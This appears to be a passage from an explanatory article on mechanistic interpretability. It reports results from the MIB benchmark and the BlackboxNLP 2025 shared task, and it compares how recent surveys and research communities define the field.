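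The most surprising result was that edge attribution patching often found better circuits than exact patching, the procedure that it approximates and that Vig and colleagues used in 2020. One likely reason is that exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another is that exact patching measures the effect of each connection alone, while isolating a circuit removes thousands at once. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because attribution patching also scores connections separately, and a learned mask, which considers them together, didn't perform best overall.

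The benchmark also favours methods that replace activations with those from a contrasting prompt. When edge attribution patching used average activations instead, its model distance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The researchers expected this because the benchmark tests circuits with contrasting prompts.

#### Finding variables

The variable track applies the interchange intervention test of causal abstraction. For addition, the hypothesis is that the network carries a one as people do. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Copying only the carry from the second sum into the first in a causal model of this method changes the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers then swap the activations that supposedly hold the carry in the language model and check whether it also answers 32. The score, interchange intervention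 accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the two models' answers agree.

The methods differ in how they divide up the activations. Distributed alignment search, from Geiger's group, learns directions that make the swaps work. The next three methods in the table learn a mask that selects some of the neurons, principal components or features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. The last swaps the whole activation vector. The scores are percentages, averaged over the layers and sets of contrasting prompts.

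| Method | Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 79 | 75 | 52 |
| Neurons | 56 | 63 | 52 |
| Principal components | 55 | 63 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48 | 64 | 41 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search trains directly on the score that the benchmark reports, so Mueller and colleagues don't find its success surprising. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer because the same kind of mask selects from both. In that comparison, the features did better only occasionally, and only slightly.

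No method did well on the carried digit. Results were no better than chance for Gemma 2 and showed only faint signs of success for Llama 3.1. These models may not carry a one at all, or they may store the carry in a form that directions can't capture.

The benchmark tests older methods only where researchers have adapted them to a mechanistic question. It doesn't include LIME, SHAP or ordinary probes, so it can't show whether those would be better for other purposes. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark reflects a judgment about what matters in a field, and this one prioritizes locating causes inside a model.

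### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In a shared task, organisers set the data and the scoring, and teams compete. The format is common in NLP, and BlackboxNLP used it for MIB at its eighth workshop, in Suzhou in November 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track.

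Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the scores of several versions of edge attribution patching and combined them with a learned mask. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gave a performance ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the version with Integrated Gradients on inputs. On the colour questions in Qwen 2.5, it barely helped, raising the ratio from 1.16 to 1.19.

Yaniv Nikankin's team noticed that a connection could score positive on some examples and negative on others, so they resampled the training data many times and dropped the connections whose sign kept changing. Their circuits imitated the models well on most tasks but failed on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where the model distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method worked very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2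 small, with a model distance of 0.02, but in Qwen 2.5 the distance was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking.

Two of the three circuit teams built on attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, and their gains came from averaging or filtering its scores. In the variable track, Arad and colleagues report large improvements from transforming the activations non-linearly. A flexible transformation may find a variable because the model stores it, or because the transformation does some of the computation itself. Probing raised a similar question, since a more flexible classifier could memorise the answers.

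Four teams is a small turnout for a workshop that had long been the largest in NLP. The organisers all worked at universities, as did most of MIB's authors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had many authors from companies and safety organisations. Only Geiger and Bau co-wrote both papers, so the groups overlap less in these two papers than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### Where recent surveys draw the boundary

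*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts an analysis as mechanistic if researchers study a model's internal parts and support causal claims by intervening on those parts. The 2020 experiments of Vig and colleagues meet both criteria. An ordinary probe fails the second, as does a sparse autoencoder that nobody has tested by intervention, but a probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis when researchers use the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps are not mechanistic because they score inputs, although researchers may use them to decide where to look.

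The survey doesn't apply its criteria strictly to its own contents. It discusses sparse autoencoders and the logit lens at length, arguing that descriptive methods supply targets for intervention. It calls causal abstraction arguably mechanistic but covers it only briefly, because the theory needs a separate framework. Its history of the field goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations and to studies from the 1990s that extracted simple automata from recurrent networks.

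Other surveys define mechanistic interpretability differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide its methods into those that observe and those that intervene, so probes and lenses qualify without a causal test. Their list of milestones includes two from 2020, the use of causal mediation analysis on GPT-2 and an early study in causal abstraction. *Open Problems* uses a different test, whether a study explains how a model generalises. All three surveys classify research by its kind rather than by who did it, and all three include work that NLP researchers did before the two communities met.

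The communities still differ in their research interests. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that NLP researchers were more interested in linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the mechanistic community was more interested in circuits and in how abilities develop during training. The mechanistic community also often followed Anthropic's lead. For example, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders prompted a lot of follow-up work. The differences had already begun to blur, since each community also did some of the other's kind of work.

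Differences in venue have probably lasted longer. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and their own new workshops, and that ACL and BlackboxNLP struggled to attract them even though the old preprint rule was no longer an obstacle. The 2025 shared task brought circuits to BlackboxNLP, but NLP researchers organised it.
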